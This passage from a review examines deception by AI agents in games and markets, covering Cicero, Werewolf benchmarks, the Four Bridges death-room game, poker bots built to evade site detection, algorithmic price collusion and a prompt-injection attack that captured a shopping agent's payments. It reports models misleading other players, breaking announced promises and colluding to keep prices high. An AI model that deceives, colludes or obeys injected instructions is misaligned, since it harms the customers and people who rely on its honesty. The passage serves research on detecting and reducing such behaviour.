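Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but it was only about half as good at persuading them. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they had not already planned. The figures for broken commitments are rough, since about half the messages flagged by the detection program were false alarms and it missed 29% of real cases. It also couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which tests a way to detect deception, notes that Meta's much larger collection of games also lacks thorough labels for it.

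People were poor judges of honesty, correctly identifying only five of the 45 lies that other humans told them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These players knew a program was taking part, which may have made them more suspicious. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, apparently through tactics more than talk. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication gave a copy an average advantage of only 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gave it 2.8. Talking may matter more with human allies, but these results give little support to the idea that Cicero won through expert negotiation or lying.

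"Largely honest" therefore fairly describes Cicero compared with human players if honesty means keeping specific commitments, but it is less accurate if hiding an attack from an ally also counts as dishonest.

### Werewolf in Game Arena

In Werewolf, players have to decide whom to believe. The Game Arena version has eight players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. The werewolves know each other. Each night they choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor tries to protect someone. During the day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to remove. The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half the remaining players.

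The usual rules made the game too easy for the villagers, because the Seer could reveal their role immediately and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. In 500 test games with Gemini 3 Pro playing every role, the villagers' side won 73% of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduced that to 57% by stopping the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and making several other changes.

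Eight models then played 31,472 games. A model's overall win rate depends on the luck of its role and teammates as well as its skill, so the researchers calculated a separate win rate for each role. They then set up another game, in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a role. Each of the first two wants their model to have the higher win rate in that role, while the third wants the largest gap between the two win rates. If two models win equally often as villagers but differ by ten percentage points as werewolves, the third player prefers the werewolf role. An equilibrium of this game determines how much weight each comparison gets.

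| Model | Rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) |

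The comparisons give more weight to strong rivals, so a rating near zero is good. Gemini 3 Pro, which lost chips at poker on the same platform, came first here. In every role, teams did better when it replaced any other model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse than their rivals as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. Other players can't treat a Seer's announcement as proof, because a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer. But the models may also have investigated the wrong players or died too early, and we can't tell from win rates which explanation is correct.

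Voting records were no better at showing which models had spotted the liars. The models usually agreed on a target during the discussion, and some may have voted with the group to avoid revealing what they knew.

### How researchers count lies

Google presents Werewolf as a safe way to study deception because models have to play both truth-seekers and deceivers (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). But a player's role doesn't show whether a particular statement is a lie, since a werewolf can tell the truth and a villager can be wrong.

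*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers said in 150 Chinese-language games between 12 models. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. They also appeared to use more emotional language, but this difference came almost entirely from the word *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Cui and colleagues did not check which statements were true, so they describe these as differences between roles, not signs of lying.

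In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which adds a Jester to the game, the speaker labels each of its own public statements as deceptive or not. This method relies on the speaker to report its own deception accurately. Milkowski's *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by their crewmates. The impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies, and deception rarely helped them win.

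Comparing words with later actions is more objective. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) does this in a survival game where models announce their next move. The announcements were false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% with it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises over eight games per model. These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's rate of under 1%, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise. A broken promise can also result from a change of plan or a mistake rather than a lie.

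Shi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using six simple games with known payoffs. Nine models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases, and in most of those, their written reasoning did not mention breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke.

### Do models deceive better than they detect?

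Several early studies suggest that language models lie better than they detect lies. *WOLF* (2025) summarises experiments in which GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor but identified other liars poorly, and others in which models both lied and were easily fooled.

Detection may be the harder task. In Cui and colleagues' study, five models tried to tell from a single statement whether the speaker was a werewolf or a villager. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The human Diplomacy players, who saw whole conversations, caught only about one lie in nine. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that people can be poor at detecting lies too.

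There is less evidence about how training through play changes this balance. In one version of *Triadic Werewolf*, the model playing the Jester writes down lessons after each game and reads them before the next. This changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. Practice also doesn't guarantee that a program will communicate better with people, since programs developed private languages in earlier self-play.

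### Ability or inclination?

A model that lies as a werewolf is doing what its role requires. Game Arena instructs models to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival. Success as a werewolf therefore shows that a model can deceive, but not that it would do so during an ordinary task.

The data behind *Telling FIBS* (2026) support this distinction. The researchers collected 1,673 false statements from players on the villagers' side of Werewolf, all from models they had told to state a particular falsehood. This suggests that models in honest roles rarely lied on their own. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), all 38 models tested lied at least once in a hidden-role game with a scripted history, but a single lie is weak evidence of how often a model would choose to deceive.

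*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that models deceive even when none is assigned the role of liar. Four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms have food and the fourth is a "death room", but only one model knows which room is deadly. A player earns 2 points for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other player and 0 for sharing it with two or more. A player in the death room loses 1 point. Nobody tells the informed model to deceive the others.

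It still has a reason to do so. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, two players must share a food room, and the average score is 1.5. If one player enters the death room, the other three can each earn 2. The informed model can also earn 2 honestly by warning the others and getting a food room to itself.

Casey and colleagues classified the informed model's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Their definition is broad and includes staying silent, which was Grok 4.6's most common behaviour. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 went further, suggesting the death room to another player in 90% and 82% of their games respectively. Explicit false statements were rare, and only one game was classified as deceptive mainly because of them.

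Telling all four players that one of them knew the location greatly reduced deception in six of the eight models. Telling the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one. The models' behaviour therefore depended heavily on what the other players knew, although telling everyone might also have made sharing the information seem like part of the task.

Honest warnings did not always work either. Players often challenged them, and those who did entered the death room twice as often as those who did not.

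The experiment shows that some models will mislead others when the scoring rewards it, even if they aren't told to. It is weaker evidence about behaviour outside games, where a model may not treat the other participants as competitors. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced its deception rate to 0%, and additional honesty training reduced it to 6%.

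## What do strategic agents do outside games?

A program that bluffs well and exploits mistakes can win real money in online poker. Poker sites earn about $3 billion a year, and probably more than $100 billion changes hands in bets, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024). Players have used programs, or bots, to win some of that money for well over a decade.

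### A business built on poker bots

One of the largest known poker bot operations began with a group of Russian students who already played online poker for a living. Bloomberg reports that their bot beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in computer poker contests in 2012 and 2013. They first ran it themselves with a few friends, then let partners run it for a share of the winnings, and eventually sold it to anyone who wanted it. Poker players called the business Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. Its income was $10 million a year at one point, according to leaked documents cited in Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation.

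These bots drew on a 3-terabyte database of past games and could exploit a particular opponent's habits, which Pluribus and Libratus ignored. Early opponent-modelling programs such as Loki and Vexbot struggled mainly because they had too little data. A network of bots that plays thousands of games a day has much less of this problem, especially if the bots pool their records.

By 2015 poker sites were using software to detect bots, so the group hired programmers to make its bots imitate human mouse movements, chat messages and pauses before decisions. Partners recruited hundreds of real people to open accounts and supply proof of identity. Unlike bluffing, misrepresenting who was playing broke the sites' rules.

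### How sites catch bots and partners

A player's winnings are poor evidence of cheating. Bloomberg reported on a professional who lost about $20,000 over a few hundred hands and suspected that the opponent had used a bot. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, luck typically shifts a 400-hand result by about 260 big blinds, while even an enormous edge of 10 big blinds per 100 hands would add only 40.

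Sites therefore look at how an account plays. In Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019), the operator partypoker credits the terminations to a fraud team that former professionals had taught to recognise suspicious patterns. 888poker (2024) analyses past hands for patterns that don't look human, and relies on player reports. It also looks for real-time assistance, in which software recommends moves to a human player.

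Players who secretly share their cards are a separate problem. Suppose a player holds two hearts and the flop has two more. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the next card completes a flush 19.1% of the time. If a partner reveals two folded hearts, only seven of the remaining 45 cards are hearts, and the chance falls to 15.6%. Several partners can make many such corrections in every hand. ACR Poker (2023) banned screen-sharing tools and virtual machines after finding that a small number of players had used them to collude. It did not say whether any of the accounts it banned for collusion were bots.

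| Operator | Period | Accounts closed or blocked | Money returned to players |
|---|---|---|---|
| partypoker | Announced in April 2019 | 277 | $735,000 |
| 888poker | 2023 | 161 | $362,893 |
| ACR Poker | Announced in August 2023 | 8 for collusion, 25 linked to them | $184,000 |

888poker divided its refunds among 4,068 players, an average of $89 each. These amounts are small compared with BF Corp.'s reported income. They also come from companies that want to reassure customers, and they cover only the accounts those companies caught, so they don't show how many bots remain.

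GGPoker, another large site, has tried to limit the information available for exploiting opponents. In October 2026 it banned heads-up displays, programs that show statistics about each opponent during play (Mitchell, 2026, *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*). It also began blocking screenshots and looking for anomalies. The ban covers all third-party poker software. Automatic warnings were due to start on December 1 (Miller, 2026, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*). Ordinary players lose their opponent statistics, but a group of bots could still record every hand it plays.

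Some private online poker clubs invite "liquidity bots" to fill seats, because people who find empty tables tend to leave. The makers of the BF Corp. bot started a company to supply them. In a US lawsuit over mobile games played for money, a judge wrote that the company Papaya used both liquidity bots and "tailored bots", according to Gambling Harm's *‘Solitaire Cash’ App Used And Covered Up Bots On Platform, Judge Says*. When Papaya wanted a player to finish at a particular rank, it used tailored bots to control the other scores, which requires no strategic skill. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires operators to act against collusion and suspected bots.

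### Releasing and licensing poker programs

Brown and Sandholm published a detailed description of Pluribus in 2019 but withheld its code because people play poker for money. Withholding it keeps the strongest programs from casual users, but it couldn't stop groups like BF Corp., which had built and sold its own bots years earlier.

Sandholm founded two companies that hold exclusive licences to earlier game-solving code from his laboratory, which made up most of Pluribus. One of them, Strategy Robot, works on government and defence applications. Wired reported in January 2019 that it had a US Army contract worth up to $10 million.

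A contract doesn't show that the methods work on military problems. Poker's rules specify every legal action and the exact value of every result. A military planner has to estimate what the other side can do and what it wants, and a program that solves the resulting game perfectly will still give bad advice if those estimates are wrong.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Companies already let software set many prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that automated repricing is widespread on large platforms such as Amazon Marketplace, so sellers there often compete with one another's programs.

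In poker, colluding players take money from another player at the table. Competing sellers can both gain by charging more, and their customers pay for it. The best-known experiment on whether algorithms learn to do this is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In their main set-up, two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. They repeatedly choose prices at the same time, and each then sees what the other charged. If firm i charges p<sub>i</sub>, it sells

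q<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>(2 − p<sub>i</sub>)/0.25</sup> / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>(2 − p<sub>j</sub>)/0.25</sup>),

so it sells more when its own price is low and its rival's is high. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. From this formula we can work out each firm's profit:

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 0.223 |
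| 1.92 (as high as a single owner of both firms would charge) | 1.92 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 (best way to undercut) | 1.92 | 0.411 |

If the firms met only once, each would undercut the other until both charged 1.47, the Nash equilibrium. When they meet repeatedly, a firm can punish its rival for cutting prices. Undercutting earns a firm an extra 0.074 in profit now. If both firms then charge the competitive price for one period before returning to the high price, the firm that undercut loses 0.115, or 0.109 if it values next-period profits at 95% of today's. A price cut therefore doesn't pay as long as the rival reacts to it.

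Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous period. After every period, it updated the entry for the price it had just chosen:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + 0.95 max<sub>p′</sub> Q(s′, p′)].

Here s is the previous pair of prices, s′ is the new pair and α controls how fast the firm learns. The firms chose random prices often at first and less often as they learned. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

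They typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from collusion, which would raise profit from 0.223 to 0.337. In comparable tests, the share fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices could just mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one firm to cut its price after training. The other firm cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The strategies thus included punishment, which makes a high price stable.

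One practical objection is that the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years with one price change an hour. A company could train them faster in a simulator, but only if it already knew how its customers and competitors behave. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises another objection, that competitors may be able to exploit such algorithms.

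Some evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that when a station had only one or two competitors, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software. The researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations had adopted it, and they couldn't see what strategies the software had learned.

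### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like the one above for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and sales, set a new price and wrote plans to use in later periods. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

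Prices still rose above the competitive level. Agents charged less when their instructions included a one-sentence reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

Language models can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms chose how much of several products to sell. Firms that could remember earlier rounds came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages, so each faced less competition.

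*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that the agents in most of these experiments are nearly identical. Real competitors use different models, private instructions and different data, and they update their software at different times. Two copies of the same model may settle on a high price partly because they reason alike, as copies of a program can in self-play. Results from matched pairs can't show whether different models would do the same.

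Rules against collusion are also enforced differently in markets than in poker. A poker site has a record of every hand and can ban players who help each other. Competition law usually targets agreements between companies, but two pricing algorithms may learn to punish price cuts without any agreement.

### Bargaining and shopping agents

Buyers and sellers have a reason to bluff about their limits. Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out a simple case in 1983. A buyer's value v and a seller's cost c are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the offers are

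buyer: 2v/3 + 1/12, and seller: 2c/3 + 1/4.

Suppose a buyer who values an item at 0.6 offers 0.483, and a seller whose cost is 0.4 asks for 0.517. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both. On average, traders who misstate their values this way lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade. A failed bluff in bargaining can therefore leave both sides worse off, whereas in poker it transfers chips to the opponent.

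Language models differ in how well they bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models negotiate as buyers and sellers of real consumer products. The choice of model significantly changed the deals users got, so a person with a weaker agent could lose money to someone with a stronger one. Some agents also made mistakes such as spending more than their budget or selling below cost.

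Sellers can exploit some shopping agents with simple tactics. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for businesses and the businesses' agents made offers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Some models were also easy to manipulate. A dishonest business could capture all of GPT-4o's payments by planting instructions through prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test.

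Sellers and platforms may learn to exploit such biases without planning to. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary strategies that harmed customers who used language models to shop. This matters more as shopping agents spread. Anthropic has published a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents (cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026).

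There is little direct evidence on whether language models misstate their limits in bargaining, but they do deceive customers in related settings. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied agents that served a business whose interests conflicted with the customer's. In one case, a charging station arrived without its power adapter and the customer was entitled to a card refund. Llama 3.1 8B lied before honesty training, but afterwards it issued the refund without making a false claim.

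The average effect of training was less clear. One model deceived customers 21% of the time before training, 23% to 25% after training that favoured the business, and 17% to 18% after honesty training. The 95% intervals for the change in deception after honesty training ran from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 13, so chance could easily explain the drop.

In the survival game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, letting agents remember their neighbours barely changed how often they lied, even though a liar should lose the trust of agents it will meet again. A poker player has less trust to lose, since opponents already expect bluffs. The agents' most common lies were announcing an attack that never came and naming one target before attacking another. Giving agents permission to lie doubled the second kind, from 17% to 34% of announcements, but had little effect on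 attacks that followed a promise of peace.

### Does practice at games improve reasoning?

Some researchers train language models on games to make them better at other tasks. Games have clear results that need no human grading, and a model that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They scored all three as wins, losses or draws, which made even the negotiation zero-sum.

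One model plays both sides, so its average result across the two is always zero. Each side may also have a built-in advantage, as the second player does in Kuhn poker. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b<sub>p</sub> of the results for each role p and rewarded the model for doing better than that average:

A = R − b<sub>p</sub>,

where R is the result of the game. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and just named a move.

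They tested the models on eight sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating a larger model's games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's play in all three games | 39.7 |
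| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |

Self-play on a three-card poker game raised the average by more than nine points, although the training contained no mathematics problems. One explanation is that the model learned useful habits from the game. When another model, GPT-4.1, classified the reasoning, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers.

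Another explanation is that the untrained model had abilities it wasn't using. It won only 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player who moved at random won 31.3%. The model probably needed to learn to reason before answering and to state a legal move, and almost any successful training could teach it that. Models that had already received such training gained much less, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improving by 2.0 points and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.4. But the training did have to be challenging, since games against a random opponent made the model worse.

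In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of games by having a language model write new ones inside fixed templates that controlled the scoring and the hidden information. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected a game if the two versions ever gave different results. This process produced 26 new games and 336 variants.

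Training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 64.9. Most of the gain came from copying the way a stronger model reasons. Imitating a larger model's play raised the average to 62.5, and self-play added the other 2.4 points. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8, and imitating it on just the three *SPIRAL* games gave 60.6, so using many different games helped a little.

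Evidence from practical work is weaker. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports that practice at Diplomacy improved a model's scores on customer support and industrial operations tests, but its author heads a company that sells game-based training.

### Do deceptive habits spread?

A model that learns to bluff might also become more willing to deceive people. In *SPIRAL*, after self-play on Kuhn poker, a model won many more games of Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to persuade the other to believe a false statement. This could be evidence of such a change, but the other models' results in the table, which shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, suggest a different explanation.

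| Version of the model | Kuhn poker | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% | 49.6% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 79.9% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 81.6% |
| Self-play on negotiation | 16.8% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary instruction training, no game training | 48.5% | 75.5% |

Practising tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information or bluffing, helped almost as much as practising poker, and ordinary instruction training accounted for most of the improvement. The better results therefore probably came from general competence. They measure agents' ability to deceive, not their inclination to do so.

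No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on poker and then measured its honesty on ordinary tasks. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that improved only by trying to win competitive encounters became more deceptive. Gemini reached 0.82 on a scale of how much deception it used, compared with about 0.40 when the researchers steered it towards honesty. Deceptive strategies also carried over to new scenarios more easily than honest ones, which had to fit the details of each case. But those scenarios were competitive too, so the results don't show that the agents would deceive someone they were supposed to help.

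Training a language model on flawed data in one narrow area can make it more deceptive in others. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models trained on badly wrong medical advice had a deception rate of 34.5% in a general test, compared with 22.2% for models trained on correct advice. Models trained on subtly insecure code scored 43.2% for strategic deception, compared with 23.7% for those trained on normal code.

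Games may be different, because their rules permit deception. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a model trained to play Werewolf, compares its deception to bluffing in poker for this reason. But the comparison doesn't show that a model will learn to deceive only in games.

Good behaviour learned in games can also carry over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games* trained a language model on games that contained only numbers, with rewards for moral behaviour. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated text-based environments. The benefit depended on the choice of game. It appeared after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot.

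The reward also shapes what a model learns from a game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The selfish version maximised its own payoff. The moral version also considered what it would earn if the other player copied its action, giving a utility of

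(1 − κ) u(x, y) + κ u(x, x),

where x is its own action, y is the other player's and κ is the weight on morality. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual betrayal pays 1 and betraying a cooperative partner pays 5. Against such a partner, cooperating is worth 3 and betraying is worth 5 − 4κ, so the moral player cooperates if κ is above 1/2. When this version later had to propose how to divide a sum of money, it always offered an equal split if it had no information about the other player's identity, even though it expected the other player to be likely to accept.

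Honesty training has also carried over in the other direction, from ordinary tasks to games. The two methods that sharply reduced deception in the death-room game came from research on training models to report truthfully about themselves. Casey and colleagues think this suggests that the honesty these methods produce is fairly general. They also suspect that a model that acquires a tendency to deceive in training will show it wherever the incentives are similar. Researchers could test whether this is true of bluffing by giving the same honesty tests to two copies of a model, one trained on Kuhn poker and the other on tic-tac-toe.
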